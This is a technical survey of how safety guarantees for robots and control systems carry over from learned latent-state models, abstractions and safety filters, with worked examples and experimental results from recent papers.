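The verifier can turn the bound on φ into a bound on true safety if it has a measure of how much h varies within each fiber. Each fiber is assigned one of its reachable states, x_z, as a reference. The fiber defect D(z) is the largest drop in h from x_z to any reachable state in the same fiber. In the fiber with h equal to 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2, using the state with h = 0.6 as the reference gives a defect of 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8. States safer than the reference don't affect the defect. D̄ is the largest defect over all reachable fibers.

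The designer must also make sure that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) for every reachable z. Mootz and colleagues call a barrier that meets this condition calibrated. For any reachable state x with latent state z, the result then follows in three steps:

1. h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z), by the definition of the defect.
2. h(x_z) ≥ φ(z), because the barrier is calibrated.
3. φ(z) ≥ −σ, by the argument about model error, if the system started at or above that value.

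Together, these give the transfer bound:

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

The choice of reference does not change the highest possible value of φ(z) − D(z). In the three-state fiber, φ can be 0.6 if the reference is the middle state, and subtracting the defect of 0.8 leaves −0.2. If the designer chooses the least safe state instead, the defect is zero but φ can be at most −0.2.

Measuring h on every state in a fiber is rarely possible, but the dynamics can bound the defect. Suppose the hidden variables start within a distance V of zero, any two values converge at rate k or faster, and the rest of the system pushes them with strength at most κ. They then stay within V + κ/k of zero. Two states in the same fiber are at most twice that far apart, so the defect is at most 2(V + κ/k) times the steepest slope of h along the fiber.

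This bound can be very loose. In the example with k = 0.8, V is 0.8, κ is 0.5 and the slope is 0.5, so the bound is 1.43. The true defect, with x₂ = 0 as the reference, is 0.4. The latent barrier is 0.5 there, so subtracting the true defect leaves a positive safety value of 0.1. If the verifier subtracted the bound instead, it would reject a safe system.

### Turning the bound into a guarantee

The transfer bound has a negative number on the right, so by itself it only limits how unsafe the system can become. To get a guarantee, the designer has to subtract both margins from the barrier that the filter enforces:

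ψ = φ − (σ + D̄).

If ψ satisfies the barrier condition, then by the model-error argument ψ stays at or above −σ, so φ stays at or above D̄. Since h is at least φ − D(z), h never falls below zero. With σ = 0.05 and D̄ = 0.4, the filter enforces φ − 0.45 as its barrier. Model error may let φ fall to 0.4, and variation within a fiber may put h as much as 0.4 below φ, which is zero at worst.

The verifier has to check the barrier condition again for ψ. The original condition required the controller to stop φ from falling when φ = 0. The new one requires this at φ = 0.45, where the controller may not have enough force. The system must also start far enough inside the new boundary, which is impossible if φ never exceeds 0.45.

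Raising α makes σ smaller. It also makes the barrier less restrictive but more short-sighted, since the system can approach the boundary faster (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025, *When are safety filters safe?*). The paper also shows that a filter can keep h above zero while its own actions make other parts of the state grow without limit. The safety function h leaves those variables out, so a guarantee about h doesn't cover them, even if they are visible. In the two-variable failure, by contrast, the growth is hidden and the filter does nothing.

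### Detectability

Detectability, a property from control theory, separates harmless losses from fatal ones. A system is observable if its outputs over time determine its whole state. It is detectable if any part of the state that the outputs don't reveal dies out by itself. An unstable system can still be detectable, as long as its growth shows up in the outputs.

In 1997, Eduardo Sontag and Yuan Wang proposed a corresponding property for nonlinear systems, called output-to-state stability. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) quotes their informal description, "if the observed outputs are small, then the state must be eventually small". When the hidden variables converge as in the bound on the fiber defect, the system has a property of this kind, with the latent state as the output.

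Safety requires less than full detectability, because a hidden quantity that never affects h can safely grow without limit. Ingalls, Sontag and Wang study a related, partial form of detectability with two outputs in *Measurement to Error Stability*. Engineers measure one output and want to keep the other small, and the measured output only has to provide enough information to bound the other.

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues turn the idea into an exact test. Let dx/dt = Ax + Bu and z = Cx, where A, B and C are matrices, and let h be a constant plus a weighted sum of the state variables. The test has three steps:

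1. Find the directions in the state that never show up in z. These are the vectors v for which Cv, CAv, CA²v and so on are all zero.
2. Among them, find the directions along which a deviation grows by itself.
3. Check whether h changes along any of the growing directions.

If h does not change along any hidden, growing direction, it is safety-detectable. The fiber defect is then finite, and every calibrated barrier carries over to the physical system with a finite margin. If h changes along even one such direction, no continuous certificate exists. The two-variable system fails this test because x₂ is a hidden, growing direction and h depends on it. It would pass with h = 1 − x₁.

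The proof of the negative half starts like Toso and colleagues' proof, with runs that the controller cannot distinguish because they differ only along a hidden growing direction. This proof uses three runs, an original and two whose starting states are shifted slightly in opposite directions along that hidden direction. Because h is linear, at every time one of the shifted runs is less safe than the original, by an amount that eventually exceeds any bound. A certificate would have to be no higher than h in both shifted runs, which is impossible for a continuous function of a bounded latent state.

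The theorem assumes that the starting states and the visible part of the state are bounded. Its negative half also assumes that the starting states include the nudged ones and that h stays bounded above along some run. Hidden deviations must either shrink or grow exponentially, which excludes borderline cases such as a cart that drifts at constant speed. The theorem therefore does not cover the encoder that keeps only the pole, so the researchers showed directly that h has no lower bound within a fiber for that encoder.

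The test depends only on A, C and h, so engineers can run it before they train a controller or a barrier. The result is the same for every controller that acts on present and past latent states. The test requires only the unstable directions that affect h to be visible, whereas the condition Toso and colleagues proved for stabilising a system requires all unstable directions to be visible.

Passing the test does not guarantee that the margin is small enough to be useful. The example with k = 0.25 passes, yet its true safety falls to −0.5. The test also requires the physical system's matrix A, which engineers usually do not have when they learned their model from camera images. For nonlinear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove that convergence of the hidden variables is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

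### Which encoders give a useful bound

In an experiment with the cart and pole, Mootz and colleagues found that the model error, which training reduces and engineers usually report, did not indicate which encoders a verifier can use. They trained 60 small encoders to compress the four numbers that describe the system into two. All the encoders learned to support predictions of the latent dynamics and to imitate an expert controller. Half were also trained with a loss term for recovering the cart's position from the latent state. The safety function was h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's distance in metres from the centre of the track.

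One encoder trained without the extra term let the cart leave the track, so they excluded it from the main comparison. For each of the others, they built a barrier from a linear readout of the cart's position and lowered it until it was no higher than h at any recorded state. They counted the estimated bound as useful if the barrier's highest possible value exceeded the sum of the two estimated margins. With α = 4, the results were:

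| | Without position term | With position term |
|---|---|---|
| Model error, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Model error, range | 0.23–2.27 | 0.38–3.49 |
| Fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The encoders that gave a useful bound had slightly higher model error on average than those that didn't, but the two groups' error ranges overlapped heavily. Their estimated fiber defects did not overlap. Without the position term, some encoders gave nearly the same latent state to a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 metres away, although h is about 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Adding the position term did not make the encoders worse at imitating the expert.

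Changing α affected only the model-error margin. Of the 30 encoders with the position term, 3 had a useful bound at α = 1, 19 at α = 2 and all 30 at α = 8. No encoder without the term had a useful bound at any setting. A designer can therefore compensate for some model error by tuning the barrier, but tuning it does not reduce the fiber defect.

Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track, so the difference was in what a verifier could prove. The remaining encoder had no such proof, and in one run its cart reached the end of the track, where h is zero, while the barrier was still at 0.26.

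Even the better encoders have no certificate, because the researchers estimated both margins from recorded states, and a worse state could exist between the samples. They also used the cart's true position for training and for measuring the fiber defect. An engineer with only camera images would need another source for that position.

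## Building abstractions that a verifier can trust

A robot uses range readings to steer past an obstacle to a goal. An encoder compresses the robot's position and readings into two numbers, and engineers divide the resulting plane into small cells. One cell near the obstacle contains two real starting states. The robot reaches the goal from one and hits the obstacle from the other. If 97 of 100 recorded runs from this cell ended at the goal, a predictor that outputs only the most likely outcome will predict success for the whole cell, and a verifier that relies on it will approve the cell. A sound abstraction keeps both outcomes, so the verifier has to reject the cell.

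In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) found a cell like this in a simulation. Their method treats the information the encoder discards as uncertainty about what happens next.

### Several next states for one latent state

One of their examples has two real variables, which change as follows:

x′ = x + y

y′ = 0.1x − y

The encoder keeps only the sum, z = x + y. Adding the two equations gives z′ = 1.1x, so the next latent state depends on x, which z does not determine. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1, and z = 1. Then x can be anything from 0 to 1, and z′ anything from 0 to 1.1. A predictor trained on squared error would output a single average, such as 0.55.

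Reed and colleagues instead use set-valued latent dynamics. To find what can follow z, they take every real state that encodes to z, apply the real dynamics to each, and encode the results. Here, the resulting set is the interval from 0 to 1.1.

This set can have a single member even when the encoder has dropped information about a danger, as with the hidden battery heat. A sound method therefore also has to check which latent states could represent an unsafe real state.

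### From real states to a finite model

Reed and colleagues first train the encoder together with two helper networks. One predicts a small ball that should contain the next latent state, and the other decodes latent states. The helpers shape the encoder, but the proof doesn't use them, because neither has an error bound.

The encoder must be an input convex neural network, which means that each output is a convex function of the input. It also needs strictly increasing activation functions and full-rank weight matrices. An ordinary network can map two separate regions of its input to the same latent state. These restrictions are meant to keep each fiber, the set of inputs that share a latent state, connected. If the real dynamics are also continuous, the set of next latent states is then connected, so the range between the lowest and highest values of each coordinate has no gaps.

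The next step maps the unsafe and goal regions into the latent space, overestimating the unsafe region and underestimating the goal. For an unsafe region, the method encodes a large sample of its states, draws the smallest convex shape around the results and enlarges it by a margin. With high probability, the shape then contains the encoding of every unsafe state. For the goal, the method keeps only the part of the encoded region that no state outside the goal could map to. As with the induced safe set, one unsafe state is enough to rule out a latent state. This step would therefore detect the battery failure, because unsafe states share the latent state of the safe run.

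To learn the latent dynamics from data, they use Gaussian process regression. For each input, it gives an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small near the data. If the true function is smooth enough, in the sense that a certain norm of it is at most B, then

|μ − true value| ≤ σB.

Ordinary regression returns one value per input, so the model takes a second input, c, for the information that the encoder dropped. In the example with z = x + y, c could be x. Letting c run from 0 to 1 recovers the interval from 0 to 1.1, and an error bound of 0.05 widens it to −0.05 to 1.15. In general nobody knows what c should be, so another network learns it from the full real state.

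Engineers then divide the latent domain into cells and add a transition from each cell to every cell that its widened set of next states touches. Everything outside the domain becomes one unsafe cell with no exit. A model checker, a program that searches all paths through a finite model, labels a cell "yes" if every path from it reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, "no" if no path does, and "unknown" otherwise. Engineers can split unknown cells and run the check again.

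If a cell gets a "yes", the "yes" also holds for every real state in that cell. Every real trajectory passes through a sequence of cells, and the finite model contains that sequence as a path. If a real trajectory from the cell failed, its path would fail too, and the cell could not have gotten a "yes". In the experiments, this result held with at least 99.99% confidence, and the remaining uncertainty came from sampling the regions.

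### What the method verified

| System, reduced to two latent numbers | Share of latent domain verified | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | over 99.9% | 8 minutes |
| 6 variables | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 variables, with an obstacle | 47% | 70 minutes |
| 26 variables | 48% | 104 minutes |

The last system is a robot that a neural network steers to a goal. Its state consists of two position coordinates and 24 range readings. A grid over all 26 variables would be far too large to check, so the proof depends on reducing them to two. This reduction is easier than the number of variables suggests, because the obstacles don't move and the robot's position therefore determines all 24 readings. The learned latent space looked like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. The result is weak evidence about a room where people and doors also move, because two numbers could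 not describe the robot, the people and the doors.

A "no" is less reliable than a "yes". In the six-variable system with an obstacle, only about 40% of the trajectories that started in "no" cells hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely. The enlarged unsafe region covered many safe states.

The most demanding assumption is that engineers can observe the full original state. Each recording must contain every relevant variable before and after a step, without noise, and the next state must depend on nothing else. A camera image does not meet this condition if a shelf hides a person. The engineers also need a smoothness bound B and a limit on how fast the dynamics can vary from one state to the next, and they must know the set of states the system can reach in one step from the domain. In every experiment, Reed and colleagues took this set to be the domain itself, which assumes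 that the system never leaves it.

The robot does not fully fit the theory either, because its range readings jump when the edge of an obstacle comes into view, which makes the real dynamics discontinuous. The regression fills in the values between the two sides of the jump. This keeps the model conservative but leaves more cells unverified.

### Bisimulation bounds and what they average over

An earlier approach accepts some error in the finite model and bounds its effect. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) describes how to learn a latent Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states and a probability for each transition. Each latent state is a string of bits. The system copies some of these bits directly from the real state's labels, such as "unsafe", and the encoder computes the rest. The encoder therefore can't merge a safe state with an unsafe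 one, as long as someone has labeled the real states correctly.

The method also trains a simpler policy that imitates the original one but chooses its actions from the latent state. For this policy, the average behavioural difference between a real state and its latent state is at most

(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ).

Here L_R is the average error in the predicted reward, L_P is the average error in the predicted distribution over next latent states, and γ is the discount factor. The difference is a bisimulation distance, which also bounds how much the probability of a discounted safety property can differ between the two.

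Nobody can measure the two losses exactly, so the researchers use samples to compute "probably approximately correct" (PAC) upper bounds on them. "Probably" allows for an unlucky sample, and "approximately" for a chosen amount of estimation error. The PAC bounds apply only to averages over the states that the simplified policy visits. For two states that share a latent state, the bound grows as the policy visits them less often, so the guarantee is weakest for rare states, which include most accidents. If the policy spends one step in 1,000 in each state, the bound is 2,000 times larger.

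The published numbers are too large to be useful as a safety guarantee. For the cart and pole, L_R was 0.005 and L_P was 0.40, with γ = 0.99, so the bound is about 40, while two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The latent model gave a discounted failure probability of 3.2%, but the bound does not exclude any value for the real system. To limit the difference to 0.05, L_P would have to be about 0.0005. The policies performed well in the real environments, so the models may be much better than the bound implies.

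### Transitions that nobody recorded

Worst-case methods try to include every transition instead of bounding an average. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a conservative abstraction. Every real state must belong to some cell, and every real step must correspond to a transition in the model. The specification must be conservative too, so "the alarm is quiet" counts as true in a cell only if it is true of every real state there.

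The most direct way to meet the second condition is to draw a box around everywhere a cell's states could go and add a transition to each cell the box touches. This requires known dynamics, and the box usually touches cells that the system can't reach. For a simulated vehicle with three variables, the resulting model could verify only 22% of the safe states.

Sampling avoids impossible transitions but can miss real ones. For the same vehicle, Peper and colleagues drew about 19 million random states, which let them certify with 99% confidence that less than 1% of random states take a step that the model lacks. They also read this as a guarantee that the model contains every transition that at least 1% of samples would take, which covers no transitions because each of the grid's 216,000 equal cells receives only about 0.0005% of the samples. The bound on the total still holds, but 1% of the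 states would fill 2,160 cells. The sampled model verified 27% of the truly safe states. Some of that gain probably comes from leaving out impossible transitions, but leaving out real ones would also raise the figure.

Conservative models can also include persistence that the real system lacks. If some states in a cell are still there one step later, the cell gets a transition to itself. The model does not record how long the vehicle has been in the cell, so it includes a path that stays there forever, and the verifier can't prove that the vehicle reaches its goal. To remove such a loop safely, engineers have to show that every state leaves the cell within a fixed number of steps. With tighter shapes in place of boxes, removing loops raised the verified share for the vehicle from 20% to 40%. In Reed and colleagues' three-variable system, slowly changing variables created the same kind of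 loop, so a finite model learned from data over the original variables failed. The latent model succeeded because it mixed slow variables with fast ones.

Noise makes missing transitions harder to handle. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) gives each transition a lower and an upper probability. The method enlarges the outcome of each recorded step to a box that covers where any other state in the starting cell would have gone under the same noise. Boxes that lie inside a target cell count towards its lower probability, and boxes that touch it count towards its upper probability. A standard statistical correction then accounts for the limited number of samples.

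A finite sample can never show that a transition is impossible, so every upper probability stays above zero. If the specification is "the alarm never rings", the worst case allows a small chance of an alarm at every step, and the guaranteed probability of silence shrinks with the number of steps, like the earlier bound (1 − ε)ⁿ for an imperfect model. Nazeri and colleagues prove that over an unlimited time this guaranteed probability is exactly zero, for every controller and any amount of data. They suggest supplying a limit on how large the noise can be. The problem also disappears for a fixed number of steps. A frame axiom excludes such a transition, which counting alone can't do.

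### Storing each variable separately

Factored abstractions keep a separate set of probabilities for each variable, much as successor-state axioms give each fact its own rule. Nazeri and colleagues tested a robot with four variables, each divided into 30 intervals, which gives 810,000 cells. A flat model stores lower and upper probability bounds for moving from each cell to every cell, or about 656 billion pairs of bounds per action. The factored model stores 120 pairs per cell, 30 for each variable, or about 97 million per action. After both programs left out unnecessary entries, the flat model used 80 gigabytes of memory and the factored model used 3.4.

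Having fewer probabilities to estimate also tightens the guarantees. For a vehicle that had to avoid a wall, 5,000 samples per cell and action gave a guaranteed success probability of 76% with the factored model and 56% with the flat one.

The method assumes that, given the current state and action, chance affects each variable independently. Suppose the robot's push opens a sticky door half the time, and the alarm rings exactly when the door opens. A factored model gives each event a probability of 50% and multiplies the two probabilities, so it predicts that both will happen in 25% of attempts, when they actually do in 50%. Nazeri and colleagues prove that if the real transitions don't factorise on the grid, no factored model can contain them, however wide its intervals.

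### A variable left out of the grid

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes the effect of dropping a variable easy to see. The tool builds a shield, a table that lists the safe actions for each cell of a grid. It simulates the system from sample states in the cell to find out where an action leads. Every variable makes the grid larger, so the user may leave some out.

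A simulation still needs a starting value for each omitted variable. For every cell, the tool uses the variable's value in the system's initial state. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can make the shield unsound. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it always has the same value when the controller acts, or if it only tracks something like cost. In their example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing and can act every 0.1 seconds. The clock that measures this interval is always at zero when the player chooses, so omitting it does no harm.

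The alarm's switch would fail this test. The tool treats the omitted variable as a constant, so if the switch is off in the initial state, the tool simulates every door opening with the switch off, finds no alarm and allows the action. The approach of Reed and colleagues would represent the variable as a set of possible values, and the verifier would check both outcomes.

### Guarantees about models and about deployed systems

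All these proofs concern a model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) separates an abstract guarantee, which is a property of the model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which is a property of the real system in its surroundings. The abstract guarantee implies the operational one only if certain assumptions hold, and each assumption should be specific enough that someone could show it to be false.

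A survey of 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring collected 423 assumptions. Of the labels given to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% sensing and perception. Perception assumptions were also less common for safety guarantees than for guarantees of feasibility or performance, even though an undetected obstacle can clearly make a safe plan fail. The survey counts only stated assumptions, so it can't show how often unstated ones were false.

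The choice of variables is an assumption of this kind, and every method here depends on it. Reed and colleagues compute fibers from the recorded state, Delgrange and colleagues start from supplied labels, and the factored models and shields start from named coordinates. A sound method can recover what an encoder or a grid loses about these variables, but not information about a variable that was never included.

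Suppose engineers omit the switch from the list and use the 1,000 recorded door openings from earlier, 50 of them with the switch on. Reed and colleagues' method assumes that identical states always have identical successors. The recordings contradict this assumption, so an engineer who looks for contradictions could discover that something is missing. If the switch had been off for all 1,000 openings, the recordings would contain no such contradiction.

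A method that allows for noise would treat the 50 alarms as random and could still certify the earlier 10% limit. A 95% confidence interval for the alarm probability runs from about 4% to 7%. The interval correctly accounts for sample size, but it assumes that the outcome at each step is independent of the others, whereas the switch keeps its setting all night.

New data from the deployment environment can test such an assumption. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this for systems that estimate their state from camera images. They build a model with probability intervals from recordings in one environment and verify it. They then collect recordings in a new environment and compute the probability that the new system still lies within those intervals. The guarantee consists of a probability that the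 model still applies and a probability of safe behaviour if it does. The method treats the controller and the physical dynamics as known, so it tests only the perception part of the model.

The same kind of check would expose the switch. After 20 night-time openings and 20 alarms, the probability of an alarm rate below 7% would be close to zero. The engineers would need those night recordings before relying on the certificate.

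## What happens when safety filters rely on learned states

Sound abstractions require recordings of the full physical state. For a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, nobody can record where every sweet is or write a formula for a spill. Engineers can instead learn a latent safety filter from camera images, but they have no proof that it works. Robots have used such filters on real tasks, so experiments can show what happens when the latent state lacks information that safety depends on.

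### From a failure classifier to a fallback action

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for hazards of this kind. It has four parts:

1. A failure classifier, ℓ. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network learns to output a positive number for the latent states of safe images and a negative number for the others.
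2. Imagined rollouts. Starting from a recorded image, the latent dynamics f forecast the results of many actions, so the robot does not have to cause more spills to learn about them.
3. A safety value, V, which reinforcement learning estimates from these forecasts.
4. A switch. Before each action, the filter forecasts the next latent state. If V is above a small threshold there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes a fallback action, the one whose forecast has the highest V.

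Leaving aside a discount factor that makes the learning stable, the safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}.

V is the lowest classifier output ℓ the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose nothing has spilled yet and ℓ is 0.8, but even the best action leads to a state where V is −0.2. Then V is also −0.2 in the current state, and the robot can no longer prevent the spill.

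In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During one unsafe sequence, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block fell from 36% to 20%. On a real robot arm handling a bag of Skittles, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6% for a controller that had learned a bad grip.

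The classifier, the forecasts and the safety value all depend on the latent state alone. Nakamura and colleagues therefore assure only that the robot will avoid failure "in its representation of the world". When they trained a simulated car's world model without right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This mistake made the filter too cautious, but missing information in the latent state can also make a filter too optimistic.

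### Hot wax and a bottle of rice

Two cooking tasks with a real robot arm show this. They come from Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

In the wax task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the wax had to stay below 72°C. The ordinary controller left the pan there, so the filter had to lift it in time. One filter used a world model trained on colour images, and another used a model that also received infrared images, which show temperature. In 20 trials each, the infrared filter always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

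In the rice task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill meant more than five visible grains. Full and empty bottles look the same on camera until rice comes out, but a touch sensor on the gripper can help distinguish them. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the researchers let the robot spill the rice and recorded each model's predictions. The camera-only model gave a spill a probability below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one, while the model with touch made that mistake once.

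Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap because the observations don't show whether the system is unsafe now. The rice problem is a prediction gap because a spill is obvious once it has happened, but the observations don't contain enough information to forecast it.

The wax filter failed partly because it did not find the right action. On average, it intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback action usually left the pan on the hotplate. The camera-only model had not learned that lifting the pan helps. In one recorded sequence where the arm lifted the pan safely, the model still predicted overheating.

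A simulated version of the wax task produced a stranger result. A car could drive across a hot region but had to leave before it overheated, and the camera showed damage only after the car had left. The optimisation worked as designed with and without infrared images, but the camera-only filter learned to stop the car inside the hot region, where it kept overheating, because the safest forecast was the one in which the damage never became visible. With infrared images, the filter learned to accelerate out.

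### Measuring how much an observation reveals

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y. Entropy, H(Y), measures the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | X) measures what remains after seeing the observation. The score is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

A score of 0 means that the observation contains no information about safety, and 1 means that it determines safety completely. Nobody can calculate H(Y | X) exactly for images, so the researchers train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and use its prediction loss as an upper estimate. This gives a lower bound on the information, apart from sampling error.

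In the wax task, the camera scored 0.221 and infrared 0.801. Ordinary accuracy made the camera look much better, at 87.0% against 96.9% for infrared, because most of the images were safe. The camera's balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe images equally, was 62.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The score does not detect prediction gaps. The camera scored 0.962 in the rice task because it sees every spill that has already happened. To find those gaps, Kim and colleagues compare forecasts 16 steps ahead with the true outcomes. Both models again looked good overall, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.988 for the camera-only model and 0.991 for the one with touch. But when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time. Most test cases are easy enough for both models, so the average score is a poor measure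 of how they handle the full bottle.

### Two remedies and their cost in caution

A robot may need the extra sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model's information score was still only 0.15, so the camera images had not become more informative. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from a better latent state or better dynamics, but the model had evidently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating.

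The camera-only filter trained on infrared still often intervened too early. The filter with a real infrared camera intervened at an average brightness of 0.695 in the infrared image, close to the failure limit of 0.75. The camera-only filter intervened at an average of 0.522, with almost three times the spread. In a kitchen, it would often take the pan off before the food was cooked.

For the rice task, they left the model unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the filter intervenes. They set the threshold by conformal calibration, using 50 recorded spills and the failure probability the model predicted before each one. To miss at most 12% of spills, the filter accepts only actions that score below the sixth-lowest of these probabilities. If a new spill comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking,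 so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or about 11.8%.

This calculation does not depend on how good the model is. A worse model gets a stricter threshold, here 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the one with touch. In new trials with a full bottle, each filter allowed 14% of the pours. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% and the camera-only filter 18%. Calibration made the two filters about equally safe, but the camera-only filter blocked more harmless pours because it lacked touch information.

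### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

Researchers can estimate a filter's conservatism before building it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) start from recorded transitions, each with a latent state, an action and a label for whether the action led to a failure. They group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

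Suppose 400 of 1,000 safe transitions lie in cells that also contain at least one unsafe transition. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of those cells to avoid accepting any recorded failure, so it refuses at least 400 safe transitions. If it accepts every other cell, it refuses exactly 400. The overlap, 40% here, is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

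The overlap is cruder than the fiber defect, but it requires only labels, while the defect requires the physical state. It depends on the size of the cells, and a trained classifier can make different decisions within one cell. The overlap is most useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells.

The test task was a ball that a planner pushed through a U-shaped maze, with one block in a random place. The encoders received two camera images along with the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed the block. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The researchers compared three designs:

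- a classifier on the latent state of an unchanged world model
- the same kind of classifier, but with the safety labels also used to train the world model
- a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels, next to an unchanged world model

Every filter was calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards. In addition, 600 pairs of scenes were created. The two scenes in each pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block was in a different position, which made the action safe in one scene and a hazard in the other.

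| | Unchanged world model | Labels added to its training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The unchanged world model's latent states had lost information about the block, although the block was in its images. The model was trained partly to recover the action from its latent states, which preserves information about what the actions affect, but the ball's actions don't move the block. In a single training run, adding safety labels to the world model's training helped very little, perhaps because the same latent state still had to support prediction, while the separate encoder had no other task.

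Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The other two filters also prevented most contacts, largely because they stopped the ball before it had moved far.

The results come from one maze and one world model. The refusal rates also depend on how well the researchers trained each classifier. A classifier that received the true positions of the ball and the block refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the one with the separate encoder, so the 16.1% doesn't measure the quality of the encoder alone.

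### What the 2% leaves out

All three filters met the calibration target, yet one accepted 15.3% of block hazards. Conformal calibration limits the average acceptance rate over all hazards. Most of these were walls, and the filter could use the ball's position to avoid them. A filter can therefore meet its target while failing to reject one kind of hazard, if that kind is rare enough among the calibration hazards.

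The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the filter can do worse than the guarantee with a particular set. It covers the chance that the filter accepts an action if that action is hazardous. The chance that an accepted action is hazardous also depends on how often the robot proposes dangerous actions, so the guarantee alone does not give it.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which here means that the calibration hazards and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The hazards in the maze came from random actions, but in use the filter checks actions that a planner selects because the world model predicts good results for them. This difference could violate the assumption, and the researchers list it as future work.

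### Search favours the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans. The model's score for each plan is its true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. That error averages about 3.2 with 1,000 plans, 1.5 with 10, and 4.9 with a million. The model's errors average zero across all plans, but with 1,000 or more to choose from, it typically overrates the chosen plan by several standard deviations.

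In practice, some plans really are better than others, and similar plans have similar errors, so the effect may be smaller. But most planners also refine the plans that look best, which directs the search towards the errors.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove how much a planner can lose in this way. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u, D̂(u) the predicted cost, and g the largest difference between them over all the plans considered. The planner chooses û, which has the lowest predicted cost, while u* is truly the best. Then

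D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g.

The outer steps use the definition of g, and the middle step holds because the planner chose û. If no predicted cost is wrong by more than 0.3, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 0.6 higher than the best plan's.

The bound depends on the largest error among the candidate plans, but training reduces the average error on recordings. A model can therefore be perfect on every recording and still be arbitrarily wrong about a state that only a new plan would reach. Overestimating the cost of a bad plan does no harm, because the planner ignores that plan. But the planner may choose a bad plan whose cost the model underestimates, which the paper calls a "hole".

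In experiments on two control tasks, a model's prediction loss on held-out recordings had a rank correlation of 0.024 with the planner's success. A measure of forecast accuracy on the states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62. In a task where a robot pushes an object, three training runs had almost the same loss, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. The proof does not depend on these figures, which are suggestive at best because there were only three runs per setting and choosing models by the forecast accuracy measure did not work better than choosing them by success.

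Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect directly by carrying out a planner's current plan after every round of its search. In each round, the planner tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and sampled new ones around them. On a task where an agent had to get past a wall, success rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

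In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems solved earlier in the search. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. So longer search is not always harmful, but the predicted cost does not distinguish the two groups.

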